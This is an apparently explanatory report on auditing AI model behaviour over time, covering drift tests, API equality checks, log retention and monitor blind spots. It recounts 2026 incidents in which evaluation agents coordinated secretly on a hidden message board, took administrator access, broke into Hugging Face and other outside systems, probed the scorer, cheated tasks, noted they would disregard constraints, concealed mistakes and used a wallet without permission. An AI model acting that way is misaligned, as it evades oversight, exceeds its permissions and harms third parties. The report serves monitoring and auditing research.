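GPT-4o, tested over the same two months, showed roughly equal rates both times, so a change in the judge or the simulated user is unlikely to have caused the reversal. However, only the opening prompts were fixed. The simulated user reacted to each answer, so a small early difference could grow over 20 turns. Fourteen conversations per test are enough to establish a reversal this large, but too few to detect many smaller changes.

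The same study found that the API is a poor substitute for the chat product. Research assistants pasted messages into ChatGPT by hand and graded its answers. GPT-4o's score for bad behaviour was 7.4 in the chat product and 12.7 through the API, and it suggested outside help about 40 times as much in the chat product. ChatGPT-5 showed slightly more bad behaviour in the chat product than through the API. An outsider who tracks only the API can't assume that chat users see the same behaviour, or even that it is changing in the same direction. Testing the chat product took much more labour, and the whole study covered only 56 conversations.

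### Disposition drift

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) points out that studies like these don't state the smallest change they could have detected. A disposition is a stable tendency, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown, and drift is any change in it. Kaplan wrote 30 questions about whether a model seeks more power or resources than its task needs, and 30 about whether it accepts human oversight, each in six wordings. A third set contained 35 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. A separate language model judged the answers.

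For the null test, Kaplan collected two sets of answers from each of 40 model set-ups. On the power and resources questions, the two sets typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% intervals wrongly indicated a change in 2 of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. The judge accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability, and most of the rest came from the models' randomness. Asking more questions would therefore improve precision more than using a better judge.

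The smallest drift that the test detects 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors. On the power and resources questions, this was about 3 points for a model that gave the desired answer 95% of the time, and 6.5 to 11 points for models whose answers varied more. Halving the smallest detectable drift takes four times as many questions. Adding wordings of the same question helps less than adding new questions, because a model tends to answer all wordings of one question alike.

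Comparing very low rates requires much larger samples. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model, far more than a small set of questions can supply.

Kaplan created drift of known strength by training copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 6,000 medical questions with varying shares of subtly harmful answers. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often each copy declined unneeded power or resources, compared with a copy trained only on correct answers.

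| Harmful share of the training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning switched on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning switched off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning off, the copy trained on 75% harmful answers drifted by 30 points, but a tester who left reasoning on would have found nothing wrong. In a further experiment, 256 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of one) cut the drift at that level from 21 points to 5. An outsider should therefore test with reasoning both on and off where the API allows, and record the setting with every answer. Otherwise, a provider that shortens the default reasoning could appear to have retrained its model.

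An overall score can hide drift too. In Kaplan's preliminary run on seven dispositions, the average moved by an undetectable 2.6 points while the desired answers on power and resources fell by about 18 points. Kaplan tested only two small models with deliberately induced drift, and no closed models or real updates. The questions were also easy to recognise as tests, which matters if a model behaves differently when it detects one.

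### Is the API still serving the same model?

Tests like Kaplan's find drift only in the dispositions they cover. A model equality test looks for any difference between two sets of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, sampled about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from a reference model and from an API, then calculated

similarity within the first set + similarity within the second − 2 × similarity between the sets

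Each term is an average over pairs of answers to the same prompt. The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they contain the same token. If similarity were 1 for identical answers and 0 for all others, the result would be twice the disagreement measure used for the noise floor. Long answers are almost never identical, so counting matching positions gives more information from a small sample.

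To judge whether a difference could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and count how often the shuffled sets differ as much as the real ones. In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that were watermarked (given a hidden statistical pattern) or quantized (stored at lower numerical precision to save money). It detected nearly every replacement by a different model, though its power was about 75% between close relatives in the Llama family.

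Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints, each offering one of four Llama models through one of nine companies. Eleven of the endpoints answered differently from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Different answers aren't necessarily worse, though, and the size of the difference was only moderately related to accuracy on a coding test.

The reference can also be an earlier sample from the same API, which is the only option for a closed model. Some tests can't use such a sample. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) validates one such test on quantized, fine-tuned and fully replaced models. According to *DiFR* (2025), it compares each API answer with about 100 answers from a trusted local copy, using the copy's internal probabilities, so the tester needs the model's weights.

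A change that affects only some requests is much harder to find. If 10% of answers come from a different model, the difference in the answer probabilities is a tenth as large. The equality test measures the square of that difference, so its signal is a hundredth as large and the tester needs roughly a hundred times as many samples. In the first weeks of Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025, which affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, 250 test prompts would have produced about two answers from the wrong servers. The routing was also sticky, so an outsider with a single account might have got almost no answers from those servers, or far more than most users did.

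*API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that would be unusual for the advertised model under any legitimate settings. On 26 endpoints that served the advertised model, its false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When 10% of the answers came from a substitute model, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. The evaluation used 143,955 answers.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) in effect uses the rule of three to estimate how many queries a tester needs to detect a substitute model. If a share ε of answers comes from the substitute, and each of these is flagged with probability s, about 3/(ε × s) queries give a 95% chance of seeing at least one flagged answer. For a small model stored at 4 bits instead of 16, s was 0.42 on a prompt with many plausible answers, so detecting a 10% share with 95% confidence takes 72 queries. Even that may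 be too few, because if 5% of the real model's answers are also flagged, the tester has to compare rates instead of waiting for one flagged answer, which takes about 300 queries. On a more predictable prompt, s was only 0.06, barely above the false positive rate of about 5%.

### Token probabilities

Before choosing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every possible token. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities with the answer. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) use these to detect changes in a model very cheaply, by sending the single letter "x", requesting one token in reply and recording the log probabilities. These vary between identical requests because of how servers group requests and which chips handle them. The test therefore averages each token's log probability over several requests, measures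 how far the averages have moved, and shuffles the data to estimate how far they would move by chance.

The researchers compared this method with two others on 290 altered copies of five small open models. Some alterations were tiny, such as a single step of extra training. The AUC measures how well each method separates altered copies from unaltered ones, and the costs are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices.

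| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Gao and colleagues' equality test | 0.670 | $146 |

They then checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. To limit false alarms, they flagged a change only when the result was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose users might expect stability because the weights are public. No provider confirmed any of them. Two of the companies they contacted didn't reply, and two declined to give details, though one of these said it made changes regularly.

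A change in the probabilities after "x" doesn't show whether the model has become more deceptive or the provider has installed different chips. The method also depends on the provider's cooperation. Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which made the one-token request impossible there. A provider could also recognise the test prompt and keep the answer to it constant.

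*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's text output. At the lowest randomness setting, a model almost always chooses its top token, so most prompts give the same first token every time. On a few prompts, two tokens are practically tied and the model alternates between them. Even a tiny change in the weights can break such a tie. Ten identical first tokens in a row would be strong evidence of a change, because an even tie has only a 1 in 512 chance of producing them.

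To find tied prompts, the tester sends random inputs three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. This has to be done before the change the prompts are meant to detect. It took fewer than 1,500 requests on most commercial APIs. The researchers tried the method on 131 endpoints. It performed about as well as the best methods that use log probabilities and cost a thirtieth as much as other text-only methods.

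### Answers that nobody collected

An operator with a full log can use it to answer new questions about how a model behaved last March. An outsider can rescore old answers with a new judge, but can't put a new question to an old version unless the provider still offers it. Chen and colleagues could measure their noise floor by running the March 2023 models twice because OpenAI still served those models. Narayanan and Kapoor noted at the time that OpenAI kept such versions for only a few months. Kirgis and colleagues could make their comparison only because someone else had stored the August results.

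How precisely an outsider can date a change depends on how often they test the model. Hourly checks can place a change within about a day. Two tests, in August and October, can show only that something changed in between, not whether it happened in one step or several. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT month by month and found that its score on recognising emotions in text rose from 24.9% in June 2023 to 28.9% in July, then fell to 25.1% in September. Tests in only June and September would have shown almost no change.

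Cost is one reason such records are rare. According to Chauvin and colleagues' 2025 study, a public project that tested five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. They suggest running a cheap test often and starting a fuller investigation when it raises an alarm. But the investigator will also need answers to the fuller set of questions from before the change, and it may be too late to collect them after the alarm. An outsider who plans to investigate refusals or flattery therefore has to ask those questions regularly before any alarm, with enough repeats to measure the noise floor, and store the complete answers.

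## What did reviews of stored agent logs find in 2026 that live monitoring had not shown?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both searched stored logs of their agents' work and found serious misbehaviour that live monitoring had missed or revealed only in part. Much of it happened during training or testing, not in customer products. The tests ran with fewer safeguards than those products have, so the rates in them don't carry over to ordinary use. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models' tendency to compromise computer systems in a later test could fall more than 100-fold under ChatGPT's production settings.

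### Four warnings at OpenAI

In July 2026 agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but many of them used an internal software service as a message board. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI describes both what staff noticed at the time and what investigators later found in the logs:

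| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed at the time | What investigators later found |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | Agents had first written files to the service on 20 April, and one had posted a request to the others on 12 May |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to the message board, but on-call staff let the test continue | Agents had gained administrator access to the service the day before |
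| 5 July | An alert after an outage led responders to the administrator access, and they rebuilt the service | Agents started a new message board on 8 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity led staff to stop the tests | Agents had broken into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July |

Staff handled the alerts of 27 June and 5 July separately. The June responders knew about the message board, but OpenAI says its existence was not apparent to the leaders responsible for the July response. The tests resumed on 7 July.

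Suppose responders start with a 1% chance that supposedly isolated agents are working together on a large scale, and that each of the first three warnings is ten times as likely if they are as if they are not. One warning raises the chance to 9%, and all three raise it to 91%, provided they are independent pieces of evidence. Each group of responders at OpenAI in effect started again from 1%, whereas a live filter would have combined the warnings automatically, because it carries its latest estimate forward.

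As of 19 July, OpenAI staff still had no sign of a link to Hugging Face, which had disclosed a break-in three days earlier. They made the connection the next day by comparing records. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' stored files, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in. CTech cites a Reuters report that OpenAI learned of the intrusion only after Hugging Face had contained and disclosed it. OpenAI says the Reuters account contains inaccuracies but has not specified them.

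The August report combines these events into one timeline of about 70 dated entries, 17 of them from before the June alert. Investigators could recognise the file of 20 April as the start of something only because they knew what came later. But not every sign required hindsight, since staff had seen the message board about a month before the June alert, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also recounts. OpenAI's summary concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", though the technical report uses "could" instead of "should".

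### A level rate and a serious change

OpenAI also ran its monitors over the stored reasoning, actions and answers from millions of past attempts at tasks. In one training run that contributed to the main model behind the break-in, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data with agents that weren't meant to have it, rose sharply. OpenAI plotted these cases on an enlarged scale, so they presumably remained a small part of the total.

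An overall rate can hide a rise in serious cases. Suppose 1% of attempts initially contain unauthorised communication, with 0.99% containing the mild form and 0.01% the serious form. By the end of training, the serious form has risen to 0.10% and the mild form has fallen to 0.90%, so the overall rate is still 1%. A monitor that tracks only this rate will not detect the change, however many records it processes.

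If the mild form doesn't fall, the overall rate rises to 1.09%. By the formula for the live monitor's detection delay, with one false alarm per million records, a monitor of the overall rate would then need about 350,000 judged attempts to detect the change. A monitor of the serious form alone would need about 9,800, but this rises to about 47,000 if the judge wrongly marks only one harmless attempt in 1,000 as serious.

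An operator who wants this advantage has to define the serious form and start counting it separately before it becomes common. OpenAI began counting it separately after the break-in, when it knew what to look for, and in a run it examined because of the break-in. Finding the same rise in other training runs would be stronger evidence of a general tendency. The retrospective analysis also found that cheating on tasks and out-of-bounds probing of computer systems increased during training, which is consistent with a general tendency but comes from the same investigation.

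### Would the later monitor have raised the alarm in time?

OpenAI claims that the reasoning monitor it was using by late August would have detected the first relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The first confirmed leak of Hugging Face's internal data came at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, so the alert would have been sent by early 10 July, about a day and a half after the new message board appeared.

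Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that over 50 agents joined the new board within a few hours of its first message and sent more than a thousand messages. A monitor that read the agents' reasoning would have had many chances to notice this activity.

Still, OpenAI had by then used the incident to improve its monitors' ability to find this kind of behaviour, at least for the retrospective analysis. A monitor will do well on a case that helped to shape it, whether or not replaying it on old logs is a valid test. The claim also needs a false alarm rate, because a monitor that pages staff about every odd message would have caught this incident too.

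Paging staff earlier would have helped only if they had acted on it. The 27 June alert came two weeks before the break-in, and the test continued. OpenAI now expects responders to its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. I think this change matters at least as much as the better monitor.

### What outside researchers could check

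Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI and received over a thousand unredacted transcripts. They estimate that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the board by 13 July, and that about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

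Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. This figure covers only agents that used the board, so it is not a behaviour rate for the models. The tests launched tens of thousands of agents, and the 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of them.

The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so these agents weren't a random few per cent. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700. The failures were on record before the break-in, so a live monitor that couldn't read every run could have started with the unsolved tasks.

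The outside review and OpenAI's own review differ somewhat on the agents' motive. OpenAI's technical report describes agents looking online for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, since many already had an answer but expected the scorer to reject it. OpenAI's shorter summary includes both explanations. As with the Claude Code complaints, people who read the logs agreed more readily on what had happened than on why.

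The researchers could check only part of the history. Their formal scope ran from 26 June to 13 July, and they concentrated on the week from 7 July. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), in a letter of 9 September, cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated these terms and allowed data on only a single week of the operation. Events in training were out of scope, so the researchers couldn't confirm that the serious form of communication rose during training. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, but the researchers state that the redactions left out nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

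### A count that kept growing

OpenAI's wider review continued after the August report. In early September, outside researchers published a case that OpenAI had not disclosed. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers had no access to OpenAI's logs, but they could rebuild the deleted pages from the wiki's public edit history.

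Five days later, Satter and Seetharaman of Reuters reported that six sets of independent investigators had found agents communicating without approval through more than ten other undisclosed websites. OpenAI replied that its review had so far found nothing else matching the severity or scale of the Hugging Face incident, according to PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents*. On 25 September, Reuters' *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (2026) reported that the company was still trying to establish how far the activity had gone.

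Reviewing stored agent logs takes months because one week of one test produced 70,000 messages, and OpenAI had to search many training runs and tests. Investigators also have to work out which outside organisations the agents affected and contact them. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September.

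OpenAI published its first six incidents under a new disclosure framework on 16 September (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). By 16 October it had published 19 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Most had happened in May or June. In one, a model used somebody else's cryptocurrency wallet without permission on 26 June, and OpenAI discovered this only in September.

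A chart of incidents by date of disclosure would therefore show a surge in the autumn, while a chart by date of occurrence would show a peak in late spring. The second chart is more useful, but its most recent months are probably incomplete because some incidents haven't been found yet. The usual correction uses past delays to estimate how many are missing. It won't work well here, because OpenAI has extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations, so the old delays would lead an analyst to expect too many late discoveries. OpenAI took months to find many of the June incidents, but it disclosed one from 6 October within ten days.

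Some of the 19 incidents cover more than one event. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes one entry that covers 27 occasions when a model left notes telling itself to disregard its normal constraints. Another covers "many" notes about concealing mistakes. The framework is voluntary and the entries have no common denominator, so the total can't show whether misbehaviour became more frequent.

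### Anthropic's two scans

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July, and by the next day Anthropic had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Claude had been told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

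The three incidents involved only six runs. Anthropic later explained that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A random sample is a poor way to find something this rare:

| Share of the runs reviewed | Chance of seeing at least one of the six | Chance of finding all three incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | under 0.001% |
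| 10% | 47% | 0.3% |
| 39% | 95% | 13% |

The last column is low because four of the six runs belonged to one incident, and the other two incidents had one run each.

The July review missed a fourth incident. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system in January, and that Anthropic discovered this only in August, after widening its search. The wider search covered 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The first stage looked for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Anthropic then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that this stage flagged, about 2% of the total.

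The scan found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding four out of four is only weak evidence that the scan misses few incidents. A scan that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The four cases also came from evaluations built by a single partner, so they may be easier to recognise than incidents elsewhere.

Evidence on other companies is thinner. The Next Web mentions a Meta model that hacked a real company during a safety test. Google's study of reward hacking, described earlier, also used training records, but it analysed one small run and did not search the company's logs for incidents. Neither source gives an incident count to compare with OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

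### Why the live picture was incomplete

Some tests were not monitored live. OpenAI already monitored many training runs and most internal use of its coding agents, under the programme it had described in March, but those monitors did not run on the July tests. The tests of Claude had a similar gap, and Anthropic acknowledges that watching the logs as those tests ran would have helped it find the problem earlier. These were gaps in coverage rather than limits of real-time estimation, because the evidence was in the logs as soon as the agents acted.

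Both companies have since extended their monitoring. OpenAI now requires monitoring of the reasoning in all training and evaluation where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

More monitoring coverage should help a good deal. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and METR judges that routine monitoring could have caught all of them. However, the list includes only incidents that somebody found and reported, so such behaviour is probably harder to catch than the list suggests. METR can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

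At other times staff saw a signal but didn't connect it with the rest. This is partly a limit of live estimation, because people have to interpret a warning before they know what will follow it. In late May the message board could have been just a curiosity, and if staff stopped a test over every curiosity, they would stop many harmless tests. By 5 July, though, OpenAI had three warnings, so better records of earlier alerts would have helped even without hindsight.

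Anthropic found a related problem in its training. Its automated monitors flagged some environments as flawed, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives, so the environments stayed in use too long. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

Some of the behaviour was also hard to monitor live because nobody had yet defined it as something to look for. OpenAI knew about the wiki posts before outsiders published them. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company as saying it had considered them similar to misalignment it had already disclosed. OpenAI also said that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting such cases. A live monitor can't track a behaviour until somebody describes it well enough for a judge to label, but an auditor can write that description later and apply it to the whole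 log.

Defining what to look for can greatly help a log search. Records of the April incident had been available for about three months, but Anthropic found all three incidents in two days once OpenAI's disclosure had given it a specific target.

Live monitors can also search more broadly, as the AI judges did when they used a user's worsening mood to find faults in ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI says that users apparently could not notice some of the problems the judges found. But agents working alone in a test have no user, so a broad search of their work needs some other sign of trouble, such as contact with a system outside the task.

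## What can stored logs not show?

OpenAI and Anthropic could reconstruct their agents' misbehaviour months later because they had kept the transcripts. Logs can't show traffic that nobody recorded or that the operator has since deleted. If a monitor blocked an action, the log doesn't show what the action would have done. A log also covers only the system that produced it, so it doesn't directly show how a new model or monitor would have handled the same requests.

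### When missing records bias a rate

Losing records at random does little harm. If a fault wipes half of a month's conversations regardless of content, the refusal rate in the other half is still right on average, and its sampling error grows by about 40%. The rate becomes biased when conversations that show the behaviour are more or less likely to survive than the rest. If p is the true rate, a the share of conversations with the behaviour that survive, and b the share of other conversations that survive, the rate in the log is on average about

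p × a / ( p × a + (1 − p) × b )

Suppose 1% of conversations contain a refusal, and users, annoyed by the refusals, delete 40% of those conversations but only 10% of the others. The refusal rate in the log is then 0.67%. With a million conversations, the sampling error is about 0.01 percentage points, so the estimate will look precise even though it is about a third too low.

Deletion can also create a false trend. Users have had longer to delete January's conversations than March's, so more of January's refusals will be missing. The refusal rate will seem to rise from January to March even if it never changed.

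An analyst can repair the estimate if the losses depend only on something the operator still knows. For example, if business customers delete more of their conversations than private ones do, and the operator kept a count of all conversations in each group, the analyst can weight each group by its true share of traffic. This fails for a group with no surviving records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), a proposal for investigating harm caused by agents, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic offer approved customers agreements under which the companies normally store nothing. An auditor can calculate only worst-case limits for those customers, as for the traffic that OpenAI's monitor did not cover.

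Some retention rules keep only the records that have already been flagged. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, but for up to two years if it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Suppose an operator applies a similar rule to a million conversations, using the judge from the earlier example, which flags 1.0% of conversations when the true rate is 0.63%. After 30 days the log holds 10,000 conversations, about half of which contain the behaviour. The operator has deleted about 1,260 other cases that the judge missed, so no later judge can find them. Rescoring the log with a better judge works only if the log includes conversations that the old judge did not flag.

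An operator could delete each conversation's text but keep its label, request type and model version. This would preserve the history of the rate, but nobody could rescore the conversations. Keeping the full text of a small random sample would allow rescoring, but would give those users less privacy. Engineers may also be barred from reading stored text, as Anthropic's engineers found in August 2025.

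### Sampling with known probabilities

Operators often store interesting conversations and only a fraction of ordinary ones. This causes no bias if the log records each conversation's chance of being stored. The analyst divides each case by that chance, the correction already described for uneven sampling:

estimate = ( J(1)/π(1) + J(2)/π(2) + … ) / N

Here J(i) is the label on stored conversation i, π(i) is its chance of being stored, and N is the number of conversations before sampling.

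Suppose an operator stores every conversation with a user complaint and 1% of the rest. Out of a million conversations, 5,000 have complaints, and 1,000 of those show the behaviour. It also appears in 5,000 of the 995,000 without complaints, so the true rate is 0.6%. The log holds about 14,950 conversations with 1,050 cases, a raw rate of 7.0%. Counting each of the 50 cases without complaints 100 times gives 1,000 + 50 × 100 = 6,000 cases in a million, which matches the true rate of 0.6%. This estimate has a typical error of 0.07 percentage points.

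If the operator later stores 2% of ordinary conversations instead of 1%, the raw rate in the log falls from 7.0% to 4.4%, even if the model and its users haven't changed. An auditor who doesn't know about the new setting would report that the behaviour's rate had fallen by more than a third.

### Which fields an audit needs

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers store the complete inputs and outputs of the model and of the software around it, with timestamps and identifiers. They also want change logs for each new version, and details of each tool, including its state before, during and after the agent used it. A shopping agent's transcript may show that the agent pressed "buy" but not what was already in the basket.

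Ezell and colleagues illustrate missing evidence with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Public advisories describe what happened, but not whether Copilot treated the instructions as its user's or identified them as someone else's and followed them anyway. The model's written reasoning might help answer this, though they note that it doesn't always match how a model reached its decision.

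Their list is meant for explaining single incidents. To estimate a rate, an auditor also needs the last three rows of this table:

| Field | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Version of the model and of the surrounding software | Match a change in behaviour to a release |
| Settings, including system prompt and reasoning effort | Separate a new setting from a new model, and rerun a request |
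| Routing, meaning which server handled the request | Compare affected requests with unaffected ones |
| Tool calls, results, errors and tool state | Work out what the agent could have known |
| Version and prompt of the judge | Tell whether two months' labels are comparable |
| Sampling probability | Weight the stored records correctly |
| Number of records deleted or never stored, by group | Limit how far the missing records could move the rate |

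### Logging duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act will require some of these records, but only for high-risk systems. These include systems used in employment, education and law enforcement, and safety components of certain products. The requirement normally doesn't apply to a general chatbot unless its provider intends it for such a use.

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, sets how long providers must keep these logs, and *Article 26* on the Service Desk does the same for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. *Article 72*, also on the Service Desk, covers monitoring after a system goes on sale.

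The first of the high-risk duties would have started on 2 August 2026, but an amendment, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed most of them. The European Union published it on 24 July 2026 as Regulation 2026/1744. The dates are now:

| Article | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Systems must allow automatic logging | 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as employment; 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I |
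| 19 | Providers keep logs for at least six months | The same dates |
| 26 | Deployers monitor the system and keep logs under their control for at least six months | The same dates |
| 72 | Providers collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's lifetime | 2 August 2026 |

The amendment didn't postpone Article 72, so the article applies from the general starting date in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. It probably has little practical effect yet, because the rules that decide which systems count as high-risk don't start until December 2027. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

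Article 12 lists specific minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. For other systems, the log must cover events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring operation, which leaves the choice of fields largely to the provider. The article does not mention judge versions or sampling probabilities. The Commission could ask for them in the guidance and template for monitoring plans that it must publish by 2 September 2027.

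Six months may also be too short. Anthropic discovered only in August 2026 that a Claude model had broken into an outside system in January. That happened in a test, which these duties don't cover, but a company that deleted its logs after six months would no longer have had the January logs. Data protection law can also require earlier deletion, since Articles 19 and 26 both contain an exception for it.

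The amendment lets the Commission's AI Office order companies under its supervision to keep data it needs to check compliance. The office supervises most systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model inside them. Such an order can prevent future deletions but can't recover records that have already been deleted.

### When a monitor blocks the action

A complete log can still lack outcomes. If a monitor stops an agent from running a command, nobody sees what the command would have done. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. The usual example is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if a judge releases them.

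Suppose an agent attempts 100,000 actions and a monitor blocks 1,000 of them. Of the 99,000 that went ahead, 99 did harm. Without the monitor, the number of harmful actions could have been anywhere from 99, if every block was a false alarm, to 1,099, if every blocked action would have done harm. The low harm rate among the actions that went ahead doesn't narrow this range, since a monitor that blocked everything would let no harm through, whatever the agent attempted.

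Randomised review solves much of this. The operator picks a known share of blocked actions at random, say 100 of the 1,000, and people work out what each would have done. If 30 of the 100 would have done harm, the estimate for all the blocked actions is

30 / 0.10 = 300

with a typical error of about 44. The harm rate without the monitor would have been about 0.40%, and roughly 70% of the blocks were false alarms.

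The operator has to choose which cases to review, because users are more likely to appeal when a block was wrong. If users appeal against 50 blocks and reviewers find 45 of those actions harmless, the false alarm rate appears to be 90%, which overstates the rate among all blocks.

Reviewers can often recognise a harmful command by reading it, but they may need to run it in an isolated copy of the system. If the actions are minor and easy to undo, the operator can let through a random 5% of those it would otherwise block and count each outcome 20 times. This method isn't acceptable for studying serious harm, but it also shows what the agent and its user did next, which no reviewer can know.

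Blocking an action can also change the measured rate of behaviours that normally follow it. Suppose an agent tries to get around a restriction in 2% of runs, and in 30% of those it later hides the traces. Hiding then occurs in 0.6% of all runs. If a new monitor ends 80% of the runs with an attempt as soon as the first one occurs, the measured rate of hiding falls to about 0.12%, although the model hasn't changed. Dividing 0.12% by 0.2, the share of runs with an attempt that continue, would restore the 0.6%, but only if the monitor stopped runs regardless of what the agent would have done next. A monitor probably catches clumsy attempts more often, so hiding may be more common in the runs it misses.

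When OpenAI's monitor for long jobs pauses a run and asks the user whether to continue, the log contains an outcome only if the user lets the run continue. Users presumably approve the runs that look safe, so the log probably lacks outcomes for most of the runs that look unsafe.

### Reweighting old answers for a new model

An operator with a log from an old model may want to know how often a new one would refuse the same requests. Importance weighting answers this without generating any new text. Each logged answer gets the weight

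w = (chance that the new model gives this answer) / (chance that the old model gives it)

and the estimated rate for the new model is

( w(1) J(1) + w(2) J(2) + … + w(n) J(n) ) / n

If the old model refuses a request 2% of the time and the new one would refuse it 4% of the time, each logged refusal counts twice. The estimated refusal rate is then 0.02 × 2 = 4% on average, which matches the new model's actual rate. This works only if the old model had some chance of giving every answer the new one might give, and the operator can calculate both models' probabilities for the logged text.

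Holding the mix of requests fixed uses the same method, with request types in place of answers. In the first section's example of traffic that moved from coding to medical questions, each coding request on the second Monday gets a weight of 0.9/0.7 and each medical one a weight of 0.1/0.3. The effective sample size, meaning the number of unweighted records that would give roughly the same precision, is about

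n / (average of w²)

The average squared weight in that example is 1.19, so the correction costs only 16% of the sample.

Long answers are a different matter. A model writes one token at a time, so the weight of an answer is the product of a ratio for each token. Suppose each ratio's square averages 1.01, whatever came before. That would be the case if every token were a choice between two options that the old model found equally likely and the new model prefers 55% to 45%. For an answer of L tokens, the squared weight then averages 1.01 multiplied by itself L times:

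| Tokens in the answer | Average squared weight | Effective sample from a million answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.10 | 905,000 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 370,000 |
| 500 | 145 | 6,900 |
| 1,000 | 21,000 | 48 |
| 2,000 | 440 million | less than 1 |
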